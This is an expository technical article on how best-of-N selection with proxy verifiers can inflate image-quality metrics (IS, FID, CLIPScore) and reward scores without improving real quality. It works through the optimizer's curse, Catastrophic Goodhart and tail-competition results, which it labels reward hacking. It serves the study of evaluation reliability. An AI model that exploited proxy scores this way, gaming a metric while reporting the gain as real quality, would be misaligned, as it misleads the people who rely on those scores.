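# Metric gaming when generated samples are selected by learned or proxy verifiers

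## Generated samples, verifiers and quality metrics

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better output from a generative model without retraining it. The model (the generator) draws N candidates, a second program (the verifier) scores each one, and the user keeps the highest-scoring candidate. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. For each of the 200 prompts in DrawBench, a public test set, they drew 64 images, ranked them with three scoring models and kept the one with the best average rank. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model that also accepts images, then graded the chosen images from 0 to 100. Their average grade was 88.08, compared with 84.29 for one unselected image per prompt.

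The five parts of the grade changed by different amounts. Originality rose from 67.58 to 75.38, emotional resonance from 73.99 to 79.34, and accuracy to the prompt from 89.35 to 93.83. Visual quality rose only from 93.00 to 93.57, and internal consistency was unchanged at 97.04. Little of the overall gain of almost four points therefore comes from cleaner, sharper pictures, at least by this grader's numbers. A person might also not notice some of the gain. Metric gaming is a rise in a measured score, intended or not, without a matching rise in the quality that the score stands for.

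### How noise becomes an image

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. During training, the developers take a real image $x_*$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_* + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

At small $t$ the image is nearly clean, and at the largest $t$ practically nothing of it is left. From many such mixtures the network learns to estimate $\nabla_x \log p(x;\sigma)$, the direction in which a noisy image has to change to become a more probable one at noise level $\sigma$. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and follows these directions until the noise level reaches zero. In the common deterministic version it solves

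$$dx = -\dot{\sigma}(t)\,\sigma(t)\,\nabla_x \log p(x;\sigma(t))\,dt$$

in small steps, 30 of them for FLUX.1-dev in the experiment above.

Nothing in that equation is random, so the starting noise fixes the final image, and choosing among images amounts to choosing among noises. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work that found some noises reliably lead to better images than others. One reason is that the noise largely settles the layout. For a prompt about a red cube on a blue sphere, one noise may lead to the right arrangement and another to swapped colors. Another reason is that the network's directions are only approximately right and the steps are finite, so errors build up along the path, more for some noises than for others. Taking more steps reduces only the error from the step size, which helps explain why quality levels off after a few dozen steps.

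### What selection costs

Written out, best-of-N selection returns

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x_1,\dots,x_N} V(x_i, c)$$

where $V$ is the verifier and $c$ the prompt or class label. The diffusion literature calls this random search. The usual unit of cost is the function evaluation, one pass through the generator's network. With $T$ evaluations per image, selection costs $N \times T$ evaluations plus $N$ verifier calls. The DrawBench run therefore spent 64 × 30 = 1,920 evaluations per prompt where an ordinary image takes 30. Ma and colleagues count only the generator's passes, so the calls to the three scoring models come on top, though those models are far smaller than FLUX.1-dev.

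There are ways to economize. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, the same researchers spent 50 evaluations on each candidate and 250 on the final image made from the winning noise, for a total of $50N + 250$. At their largest N, 256, that is 13,050 evaluations for one picture. (Steps and evaluations are not always the same thing. The solver for the ImageNet runs, Heun's method, needs two evaluations per step.)

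### Kinds of verifier

A ground-truth oracle is a verifier that returns whether a candidate is truly correct. Proof checkers do this for formal mathematics, but no such oracle exists for images.

A metric oracle selects samples using the final evaluation metric or the model that metric is based on. It therefore selects for the reported score, which may differ from the quality people care about. Ma and colleagues use one as a proof of concept but say it is mostly impractical, because people generating images seldom know the details of the final evaluation.

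Everything else is a proxy verifier, which approximates the quality that people want:

- A classifier returns its probability or raw score for the label that the generator received, so a picture that should show a husky scores well if the classifier's output for "husky" is high.
- A perceptual or preference score comes from a network fitted to people's opinions of pictures.
- A reward model is the same idea in language work: developers train a network on human comparisons between answers, and it returns one number for a question and an answer. The line between reward models and preference scores is mostly habit.
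- A unit test runs a generated program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Passing is good evidence, but a wrong program can pass tests that miss its bug.

Three scorers recur in the image experiments, and they are the three behind the DrawBench result.

CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between the CLIP features of an image and its prompt, with negative values set to zero and the rest multiplied by 2.5. CLIP is a pair of image and text encoders that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs to match pictures with captions. Ma and colleagues use the CLIP-L version.

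The LAION aesthetic predictor takes only an image as input and returns a score from 0 to 10. It is a single linear layer on top of CLIP-L's image features, trained to predict people's ratings of how good synthetic images look.

ImageReward estimates general human preference for an image given its prompt. It is a version of BLIP, a network for images and text, trained further on people's ratings and rankings of images for agreement with the prompt, aesthetic quality and harmlessness.

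Two of these three scorers use the same CLIP-L features. If those features miss a flaw, both scores can rise on the same bad image, so their agreement is weaker evidence of quality than it appears.

### Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance

Research on image generators has mostly relied on metrics for whole collections of images. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, introduced the Inception Score (IS), which uses the class predictions of Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet:

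$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))\big)$$

Here $p(y|x)$ is the classifier's distribution over labels for one image, $p(y)$ is the average of those distributions over all images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The exponent equals the entropy of $p(y)$ minus the average entropy of $p(y|x)$, so IS is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary across images. If every image gets the same label, IS is 1. If the classifier is certain about every image and the labels are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, IS is 1,000.

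A generator could reach the maximum Inception Score (IS) by repeating one picture per class. Salimans and colleagues found that models with even partial collapse scored relatively low, while *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) warns that IS can stay good when a model has collapsed onto a few outputs. Both are possible because IS falls when a generator loses whole classes, but not when it loses variety within a class. IS is also calculated without using real images.

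That last point led Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, to propose the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Their method passes real and generated images through Inception-V3, takes the 2,048 features from its last pooling layer, and fits a Gaussian to each of the two clouds of features. With means $\mu_r, \mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r, \Sigma_g$ for real and generated images,

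$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

and lower is better. With a single feature the formula shrinks to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(s_r-s_g)^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation. A generator can thus match the average real image perfectly and still get a poor FID because its images are too alike.

Both metrics describe a set of images, normally 50,000, but most verifiers score one image at a time. Suppose a third of a generator's huskies face the camera, and a classifier always scores those above the rest. If we keep the highest-scoring of N = 8 samples, the husky we keep faces the camera 96% of the time, since $1-(2/3)^8 \approx 0.96$. Every picture may be excellent, but the set has lost nearly all its other poses, and a score for a single image can't measure that loss. Diffusion researchers use the term verifier hacking for selection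 that converges on a verifier's biases in this way.

### Precision and recall

FID reacts to lost variety, but it combines variety and quality into one number. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) compared four setups of StyleGAN, a face generator. Two had almost equal FIDs, although one made good faces with limited variety and the other made varied faces, nearly all of them visibly poor. FID can also miss low variety. For ImageNet classes such as "Lemon" and "Broccoli", another generator, BigGAN, reproduced very little of the real variety but still had a good FID, because the real images in these classes do not vary much.

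Their remedy is a pair of numbers. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones. To decide what "among" means, they compute features for both sets with VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, and draw a sphere around each point that reaches its third-nearest neighbor in the same set. The spheres together approximate the region that the set occupies. Let $\Phi_r$ and $\Phi_g$ be the two sets of features, and let $f(\phi,\Phi)$ be 1 if the point $\phi$ lies inside at least one sphere of $\Phi$ and 0 otherwise. Then

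$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|\Phi_g|}\sum_{\phi_g\in\Phi_g} f(\phi_g,\Phi_r), \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{1}{|\Phi_r|}\sum_{\phi_r\in\Phi_r} f(\phi_r,\Phi_g)$$

In the husky example, precision would stay high or rise and recall would fall.

Isolated generated images can inflate recall. *Rarity Score* (2022) points out that such an image is far from its third-nearest neighbor, so its sphere is huge and can cover real images that the generator could never produce. A verifier that removes these images will lower recall even if no real variety disappears, so a drop in recall after selection may overstate the loss of variety. Partly for this reason, *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposes density and coverage as replacements. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) treats precision, recall and several of their successors as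 the end points of a longer curve, so any one pair of numbers leaves out the points between them.

### Three outcomes behind one rising number

A higher score after selection may mean that the individual samples are better, that they are good but more alike, or that the metric moved with no visible change in the images. The table gives the readings expected in each case if the measurements work as intended.

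| Outcome | Score used for selection | Metric with unrelated features and training data | Recall | Blind human ratings of single images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better samples | improves | improves | roughly holds | improve |
| Good samples, less variety | improves | improves per image, may worsen for the set | falls | hold or improve |
| Gain in the metric alone | improves | barely moves | no fixed pattern | do not move |

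Early evidence suggests that selection can yield better samples. Salimans and colleagues asked paid online workers to tell generated images from real ones in an even mix, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. The workers were right 78.7% of the time, but only 71.4% when the researchers kept just the top 1% of generated images by Inception Score. The score therefore captured some of what makes images look real to people. The test did not measure variety, however, and the researchers questioned how familiar the workers were with the images and how motivated they were, since they themselves could sort the unfiltered images with over 95% accuracy. They also warned that optimizing Inception Score directly would produce adversarial examples, which are images that the classifier scores highly for reasons unrelated to how they look.

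*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest demonstration that selecting samples can improve FID without clearly improving the images. The researchers generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2, gave each image a sampling weight, tuned the weights to minimize FID, and drew 50,000 images by those weights. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, a 66% drop that would count as a major breakthrough for a new model, but the researchers saw no clear improvement in the images. Obvious flaws were about as common in the faces with the largest weights as in those with the smallest.

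They then recomputed the distance in other feature spaces. It fell by only 4% in CLIP's features, but by 37% in those of ResNet-50, a different network also trained to classify ImageNet. A held-out metric (one not used in selection) can therefore still confirm a gain that is mostly empty if its features were learned from the same data as the verifier. I would put more weight on the 37% than on the 66%, because a held-out metric is what a careful researcher would use. The same caution applies to precision and recall, because VGG-16 is also an ImageNet classifier.

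The DrawBench result is hard to place in this table. The experiment keeps one image per prompt, so it cannot show whether selection preserved the variety of the 64 candidates. Gemini is a held-out metric because it took no part in the selection, but it may favor the same kinds of images as the three scorers. Ma and colleagues note that the aesthetic predictor often favors highly stylized images. Originality rose by almost eight points while visual quality stayed flat. Selection may have found more inventive interpretations of the prompts, or the grader and the verifiers may share a bias toward stylized pictures. Blind human ratings of selected and unselected images for the same prompts could distinguish between these explanations.

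## What probability theory predicts when the highest score is chosen

If a verifier scores 100 images of exactly equal quality and makes a random error on each, the highest score will be well above the average, entirely because of error. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the bidder who wins an auction has often overestimated the prize. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved a version for decisions in general. If people take value estimates at face value and pick the highest, the option they pick is on average worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

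Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is off by a standard normal error. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. It shrinks when the options truly differ in value, because an error must then be larger to change the winner. (Smith and Winkler later replaced some of their simulated figures in a *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007), but this pattern survived.)

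Their remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) recounts. The analyst treats the true values as draws from one population and pulls each estimate toward the population's average, with noisier estimates pulled more. In best-of-N selection, if the verifier is equally noisy for every candidate, all scores shrink by the same factor and the same candidate wins. Shrinkage then corrects only the estimate of the winner's quality.

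### The Gaussian selection formula

The size of the curse is easy to calculate if everything is Gaussian. Let $V$ be the verifier's score and $X$ any other property of a candidate, such as its true quality or its score on another metric. If $X$ and $V$ are jointly Gaussian, then $X$ splits into a part that follows $V$ along a straight line and a remainder $\eta$ that is independent of $V$:

$$X-\mathbb{E}[X]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)}\,\big(V-\mathbb{E}[V]\big)+\eta$$

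Choosing by $V$ has no effect on $\eta$, which still averages zero for the winner. The winner's score lies on average $\mathrm{sd}(V)\,m_N$ above the mean, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ independent standard normal draws. The expected gain in $X$ is therefore

$$\Delta X=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,V)}{\mathrm{sd}(V)}\,m_N$$

or, equivalently, the correlation of $X$ with $V$ times $\mathrm{sd}(X)$ times $m_N$. The values of $m_N$ are 0.56, 1.03, 1.77 and 2.51 for N = 2, 4, 16 and 100. They stay below $\sqrt{2\log N}$ and grow at about that rate for large N, so each further gain costs more than the last. Going from 16 candidates to 100 multiplies the generator's work by more than six and the gain by only 1.42.

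How well selection works depends on the correlation between the verifier's scores and quality among candidates for the same prompt. A verifier can agree well with people across a test set because some prompts are easier than others, and still be poor at ranking 100 attempts at one prompt. In that case, its published agreement with people overstates what selection can achieve.

### When the verifier and the metric share errors

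Now suppose that the verifier and the evaluation metric make some of the same mistakes. Let $Q$ be true quality, $S$ an error common to both, and $U$ and $W$ the errors that belong to the verifier and the metric alone:

$$V=Q+S+U,\qquad E=Q+S+W$$

All four terms are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. The verifier's score then has variance 3, so its standard deviation is 1.73. Its covariance with quality is 1, and its covariance with the metric is 2, since both $Q$ and $S$ appear in each. At N = 100 the formula gives these gains:

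| What is measured | Covariance with the verifier | Expected gain at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own score, $Q+S+U$ | 3 | 4.34 |
| Metric with the shared error, $Q+S+W$ | 2 | 2.90 |
| Metric without the shared error, $Q+W$ | 1 | 1.45 |
| True quality, $Q$ | 1 | 1.45 |

Quality rises by about one and a half standard deviations, but the metric rises twice as much, and half of its gain comes from error it shares with the verifier. If researchers evaluated with the verifier itself, as a metric oracle does, two thirds of the reported gain would be error. The metric's private error $W$ adds nothing to the expected gain because the verifier can't select for it. A noisy metric can therefore measure the average gain in quality, given enough prompts, if its noise is independent of the verifier's score.

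Drawing more samples doesn't change these proportions. Under the Gaussian assumptions the empty share of the metric's gain is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

for every N. If the shared error had a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the empty share would drop from a half to a fifth.

$V$ and $E$ alone are also not enough to estimate that share. If $S$ were a real virtue of the images that $Q$ had left out, both scores would behave exactly as before, but the whole gain of 2.90 would be real. The possible shared preference for stylized pictures in the DrawBench experiment could be a real virtue or an error, depending on whether the people who asked for the pictures also prefer them. Determining which it is requires a third measurement with different errors.

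### Why quality can fall

In the example so far quality always rises, only more slowly than the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, write the same point as an identity. Let a proxy score be true quality $Q$ plus an independent error $Z$, both Gaussian. Given a score of $v$, expected quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid V=v]=\mathbb{E}[Q]+\big(v-\mathbb{E}[Q]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

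If a proxy score is the sum of true quality and independent Gaussian error, selecting for a higher score raises the expected value of each in proportion to its variance. Quality's share is positive, so expected quality always rises with the score. In some experiments, however, quality eventually fell as the proxy score rose, so independent Gaussian error cannot fully explain those results.

A rare, large error is enough to make the quality of the selected candidate fall. Suppose quality is standard normal and the verifier measures it exactly, except that it adds ten undeserved points to one candidate in a hundred. Any candidate with the extra points beats every candidate without them.

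The expected quality of the winner is 1.54 with 20 samples, 1.09 with 100, and 0.83 with 200, where a flawless verifier would reach 2.75. Quality falls because the chance that at least one candidate in the batch has the bonus rises from 18% at 20 samples to 87% at 200, and a single candidate with the bonus is on average an ordinary one. At 1,000 samples, quality is back to about 1.5 because roughly ten candidates have the bonus and the verifier ranks those ten correctly.

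There is no such recovery if the errors have no typical maximum size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens to quality when the score exceeds a threshold $t$ and the threshold keeps rising, which is close to what best-of-N selection does at large N. They assume that quality and error are independent. The error is subexponential, meaning that when the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Quality has a finite mean and a sufficiently thinner tail than the error. Then

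$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[Q\mid Q+Z\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[Q]$$

and selection ends up no better than picking at random.

For an error with such a heavy tail, the chance of exceeding $t$ is almost the same as the chance of exceeding $t-1$ when $t$ is large, so a good candidate, which needs a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold, is hardly more likely to pass than a bad one. With a Gaussian error, the ratio of the second chance to the first grows without limit as $t$ increases, and good candidates pass far more often. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for errors with tails at least this thin, expected quality also grows without limit if the error is independent of quality and quality has no upper limit.

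Which case applies to real verifiers is an empirical question, and the evidence from Kwa and colleagues leans toward thin tails. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 sequences from the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were approximately normal. That sample is large enough to show about as much of the tail as matters when choosing among a few hundred candidates. However, it shows the distribution of scores rather than errors, and it covers only one reward model on short texts. Kwa and colleagues also expect the errors of real reward models to depend on quality, so the reassuring theorem may not apply even if the tails are thin.

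A reward model's errors can depend on a candidate's quality or on how unusual the candidate is. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that was trained only on answers for which longer was better, so it keeps rewarding length after length has stopped helping. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes the general mechanism. A reward model is accurate on typical outputs, but a larger N brings in more atypical ones, where high scores may rest on spurious correlations. Expected quality then no longer rises in a straight line with the score, as it does in the Gaussian formula, and it may fall at the high scores that selection favors.

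### A race between right and wrong answers

Quality can also fall when scores are perfectly Gaussian, if the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) work this out in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* for tasks where each answer is right or wrong, such as mathematical problems. The prompt about a red cube on a blue sphere is also such a task if only the arrangement counts.

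Let $p$ be the chance that one sample is right. Among $N$ samples there are then about $Np$ right answers and $N(1-p)$ wrong ones. Best-of-N selection succeeds if the top score among the right answers, $M_c$, is higher than the top score among the wrong ones, $M_w$. For large groups, extreme value theory supplies the approximate distribution of each maximum. It is a typical value $b$ plus a fluctuation of size $a$ times a random variable $Z$ with a standard distribution, so that

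$$\Pr(M_c>M_w)\approx\Pr(\alpha_N Z_c-Z_w>-\beta_N),\qquad \alpha_N=\frac{a_c}{a_w},\quad \beta_N=\frac{b_c-b_w}{a_w}$$

where $\beta_N$ is the lead of the right answers, in units of the wrong answers' fluctuation. If $\alpha_N$ settles at a finite positive value, accuracy goes to 1 when $\beta_N$ grows without limit, to 0 when it falls without limit, and to something in between when it also settles. The theorem has corresponding conditions for $\alpha_N$ going to zero or infinity.

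If the scores of right and wrong answers are Gaussian, with means $\mu_c,\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c,\sigma_w$, the maximum of $m$ draws from either group is typically about $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. Only the second term grows with $m$, so at large N the highest score comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, whatever the means are. Going from one sample to two raises accuracy exactly when a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, which here means $\mu_c>\mu_w$. Comparing the means and comparing the standard deviations gives four phases.

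| Scores of right answers, relative to wrong ones | From one sample to two | Limit for very large N | Typical course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher mean, equal or larger spread | accuracy rises | 100% | steady improvement |
| Lower mean, larger spread | accuracy falls | 100% | decline, then recovery |
| Higher mean, smaller spread | accuracy rises | 0% | improvement, then decline |
| Lower mean, equal or smaller spread | accuracy falls | 0% | steady decline |

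Yano and colleagues call the case in the third row reward hacking. They also find the conditions for it in real scores, where right answers had higher means throughout and wrong answers often had the larger variance.

To estimate where the decline begins, they set the two typical maxima equal and solve for the number of samples:

$$n^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

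With a gap of 1 between the means and 0.4 between the spreads, $n^\star=e^{3.125}$, or about 23 samples. Halving the gap between the spreads to 0.2 raises $n^\star$ to about 268,000, which makes the decline irrelevant in practice.

Yano and colleagues call $n^\star$ a crossover scale rather than the exact optimum. It marks roughly where the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one, and it does not depend on $p$. In their simulations it fell close to the observed peak, but it can be further off. Suppose half of all answers are right, with scores from $N(1,1)$, and the wrong ones have scores from $N(0,1.4^2)$. Numerical integration gives an accuracy of 50% for one sample, 61% for two, and a peak of 67% at about eight. Accuracy then falls to 65% at 23 samples, where the formula puts the crossover, 56% at 100, and 48% at 300, which is worse than no selection. The formula overshoots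 the best N by a factor of three here, but this lowers accuracy by only about two percentage points because the peak is flat.

Even when correct answers dominate the highest scores, an imperfect verifier's failure rate falls more slowly with N than a ground-truth oracle's. The oracle fails only if all N samples are wrong, which has probability $(1-p)^N$ and so falls exponentially. With Gaussian scores, the imperfect verifier's failure rate falls only as a power of N.

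These results all assume independent samples and continuous score distributions, and the limits in the table are of little use for small N. Gaussian maxima approach their limiting distribution slowly, so even a correctly identified phase may not describe a batch of 16 samples.

### How far selection moves the generator

Selection replaces the generator's distribution by a new one that favors high scores. For best-of-N selection, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

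$$K_N=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

If no two candidates can tie, each score can be replaced by its percentile $u$ among the generator's outputs. For an ordinary sample, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the winner of $N$ it has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence is the winner's average of $\log(Nu^{N-1})$. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ under this density, the divergence equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 0.19 for $N = 2$, 1.84 for $N = 16$ and 3.62 for $N = 100$. This result doesn't depend on the verifier's accuracy, so a perfect verifier and a useless one produce the same divergence as long as neither gives ties.

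*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. With only a few samples, selection already returns the good output almost every time, so adding more changes almost nothing. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2\approx0.69$, while the formula keeps growing with $N$. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice in a batch, or more exactly when $N^2$ times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. Beirami and colleagues note that *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to continuous outputs, such as those of diffusion models, where exact repeats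 are very unlikely.

The divergence limits how much quality selection can add. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, combine this limit with a second one, from the amount of data behind the verifier. In their model each possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A given prompt makes each response admissible with probability $p$. The selector knows the outcomes of $M$ pairwise comparisons, whose pairs were fixed without knowledge of the rewards, and it may move at most a divergence $K$ away from a base generator that also knows nothing about rewards. Its expected gain $\Delta$ over the base generator then satisfies

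$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Apart from constants and $p$, the gain is at most of order $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,K\}}$.

The proof handles the two limits separately. For the divergence, it uses a standard inequality: the average of any function $f$ under a new distribution is at most the divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of $e^f$. Take $f=t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen response, $\mu$ the mean reward and $t$ any positive number. Under the base generator $R$ is an ordinary Gaussian reward, so the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Hence

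$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

and the best choice, $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For N = 100 this ceiling is $2.69\sigma$. Best-of-N selection with a perfect verifier gains $2.51\sigma$, so it uses its divergence efficiently.

The part of the proof about data starts from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The selector has no information about any others, so choosing one of them yields only the average reward. Of those $2M$, about $2pM$ are admissible for the prompt. Even with their exact rewards, the selector could do no better than the highest of about $2pM$ Gaussian draws, which lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above the mean.

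Aouad and colleagues also show that a selector can reach the same order of gain by comparing every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ responses once. The construction still works when comparisons are noisy, but with a smaller constant.

Because of the logarithm, the data ceiling rises slowly as relevant comparisons are added. A thousandfold increase, from $pM$ = 1,000 to a million, raises it by only 38%. The data ceiling also suggests a limit on N. With $pM$ = 100, it becomes the lower of the two ceilings at about 550 samples, and beyond that a larger N increases divergence without raising the data ceiling.

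The model's weak point is its assumption that rewards are independent, which means learning that one response beats another tells us nothing about a third. A real verifier generalizes from its training images to new ones, and it may start from features learned on hundreds of millions of images, as CLIP's were. The parameter $p$ represents this generalization only crudely. The square root of the logarithm is a plausible shape for diminishing returns, but I wouldn't use the formula to choose N for an actual image verifier.

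### Average reward and win rate

Theorists' verdict on best-of-N selection depends partly on how they measure its performance. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses expected true reward and assumes that the reward model has a small mean squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs, which still allows large errors on rare outputs. For example, if the root mean squared error is 0.1 and all of it comes from 1% of outputs, the error on those outputs can be as large as 1. A batch of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them, and if the error raises their scores, best-of-N selects one of them. When the same mean squared error is concentrated on ever rarer outputs, the worst-case loss grows like $\sqrt{N}$ times the root mean squared error.

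Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use win rate instead, the probability that the selected output beats a fresh sample from the generator in true quality, with ties counted as half. They measure the reward model by $\varepsilon$, roughly how often it disagrees with the truth about which of two ordinary outputs is better. The shortfall in win rate against a better generator $\pi^*$ is then at most of the order of

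$$N\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)+\mathcal{E}_{N/\log(1/\varepsilon)}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the generator in use. The first term is the cost of reward hacking and grows with N. In the second, $\mathcal{E}_M$ measures how much of $\pi^*$ consists of outputs that $\pi^*$ produces more than $M$ times as often as the generator in use. It shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain such outputs.

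With the best N, the sum is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest worst-case shortfall that any method can guarantee from the same samples and scores. Under expected reward, however, tuned best-of-N selection is not optimal in general. Both results can hold because a disastrous choice can reduce expected reward by any amount but can lose only one comparison. If one selected image in twenty is grotesque, those images lower the win rate by at most five percentage points, however bad they are. Win rate suits a leaderboard of pairwise votes, but expected reward is the safer measure when rare failures do serious harm.

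In both analyses, too large an N does harm. Sriraman and Block prove that this problem disappears for win rate if the selector returns a random candidate from a fixed top fraction of the batch instead of the top-scoring one. More samples then make the cutoff more precise without making it more extreme. Someone still has to choose the fraction, and a bad choice does as much harm as a bad N.

Win rates also look better when they are measured by the verifier's own scores. Beirami and colleagues show that, on this measure, the winner beats a fresh sample with probability at most $N/(N+1)$, which is 99% for N = 100. In the shared-error example above, the same winner beats a fresh sample in true quality only about 86% of the time.

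### Selection and the Fréchet distance

The results so far concern single outputs, but FID compares whole sets. Suppose images have just one feature, with real images distributed as $N(0,1)$ and generated ones as $N(-0.5,1)$. The generator has the right variety but sits half a unit too low, and the verifier picks the candidate with the highest feature value. The one-feature formula for the Fréchet distance then gives these values:

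| N | Mean of selected images | Standard deviation | Fréchet distance to real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 1.27 | 0.54 | 1.8 |

Choosing the better of two samples nearly removes the generator's bias, and the distance falls by more than 80%. With four candidates, the mean is above the real mean by about as much as it was below it without selection. The images are also more alike, so the distance is larger than without selection. At N = 16, the distance is seven times its original value. Most of it comes from the error in the mean, and the loss of spread adds about 0.2.

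The verifier's score rises at every step in this table. If a higher feature value is better, for instance because the feature is sharpness, every increase in N also improves the average image. The Fréchet distance gets worse because the set no longer resembles the real photographs. If the feature is a quirk of the verifier, the images get no better, but FID still improves at N = 2. One FID reading therefore can't show whether selection corrected a flaw in the images or favored a quirk that happened to improve FID.

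The best N depends on where the generator starts. A perfect generator, already at $N(0,1)$, gets worse with the first extra candidate, as its distance rises from 0 to 0.35. A generator that starts at −2 improves, with its distance falling from 4 to 0.26 by N = 16.

The distance also depends on how closely the verifier tracks the feature. If the correlation is 0.5 instead of 1, the generator that started at −0.5 has a distance of 0.05 at N = 2, less than 0.01 at N = 4, and 0.16 at N = 16. The weaker verifier overshoots at a larger N, and it gives a smaller distance than the perfectly correlated one at N = 4 and N = 16, although it measures the feature less accurately. These figures assume that the generator is Gaussian and that the verifier's score and the feature are jointly Gaussian. Real FID combines such effects over 2,048 correlated features, and selection may correct some of them while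 overshooting on others.

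## Experiments in which the verifier is the evaluation metric

When the verifier is also the evaluation metric, the two share every error. In the Gaussian example with a shared error, two thirds of the gain measured with such a metric oracle is error. The fraction for a real metric could be higher or lower, and researchers can estimate it only if they also measure the selected images another way.

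### The two oracles on ImageNet

Ma and colleagues tested one oracle for Inception Score (IS) and another for Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on SiT-XL, a model that generates 256 × 256 images of a given ImageNet class. They repeatedly doubled the number of candidates, N, from 2 to 256.

The IS oracle selects each image separately. The model generates N images for a class label, Inception-V3 computes the probability of that label for each one, and the oracle keeps the image with the highest probability. This probability is not the Inception Score, which is defined only for a set of images. But because the class labels are random, the average prediction stays spread over all 1,000 classes, so the set's score depends almost entirely on how confident the classifier is about each image.

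IS is sensitive to that confidence. Suppose the classifier gives every image the same probability for its intended label and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999. The IS is 362 if that probability is 0.90 and 882 if it is 0.99, though a person would hardly see the difference between the two sets. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an IS of 232 for the 50,000 real photographs in ImageNet's validation set. An IS far above that can't mean that the generated images are more realistic than photographs.

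The FID oracle is more complicated because a single image has no FID. It builds up a set step by step:

1. The model draws 1,024 images at random, and the oracle computes the mean and covariance of their Inception features.
2. The model generates several candidate batches. For each one, the oracle computes what the FID of the set would be if that batch joined it.
3. The batch with the lowest resulting FID joins the set.
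4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the set has 50,000 images.

This procedure is greedy because it makes the best choice at each step, and later batches can compensate for that choice but not undo it. Early choices also move the mean of the set more. With batches of 256, for instance, the first choice moves it a fifth of the way toward the new batch's mean, and the last moves it half a percent of the way.

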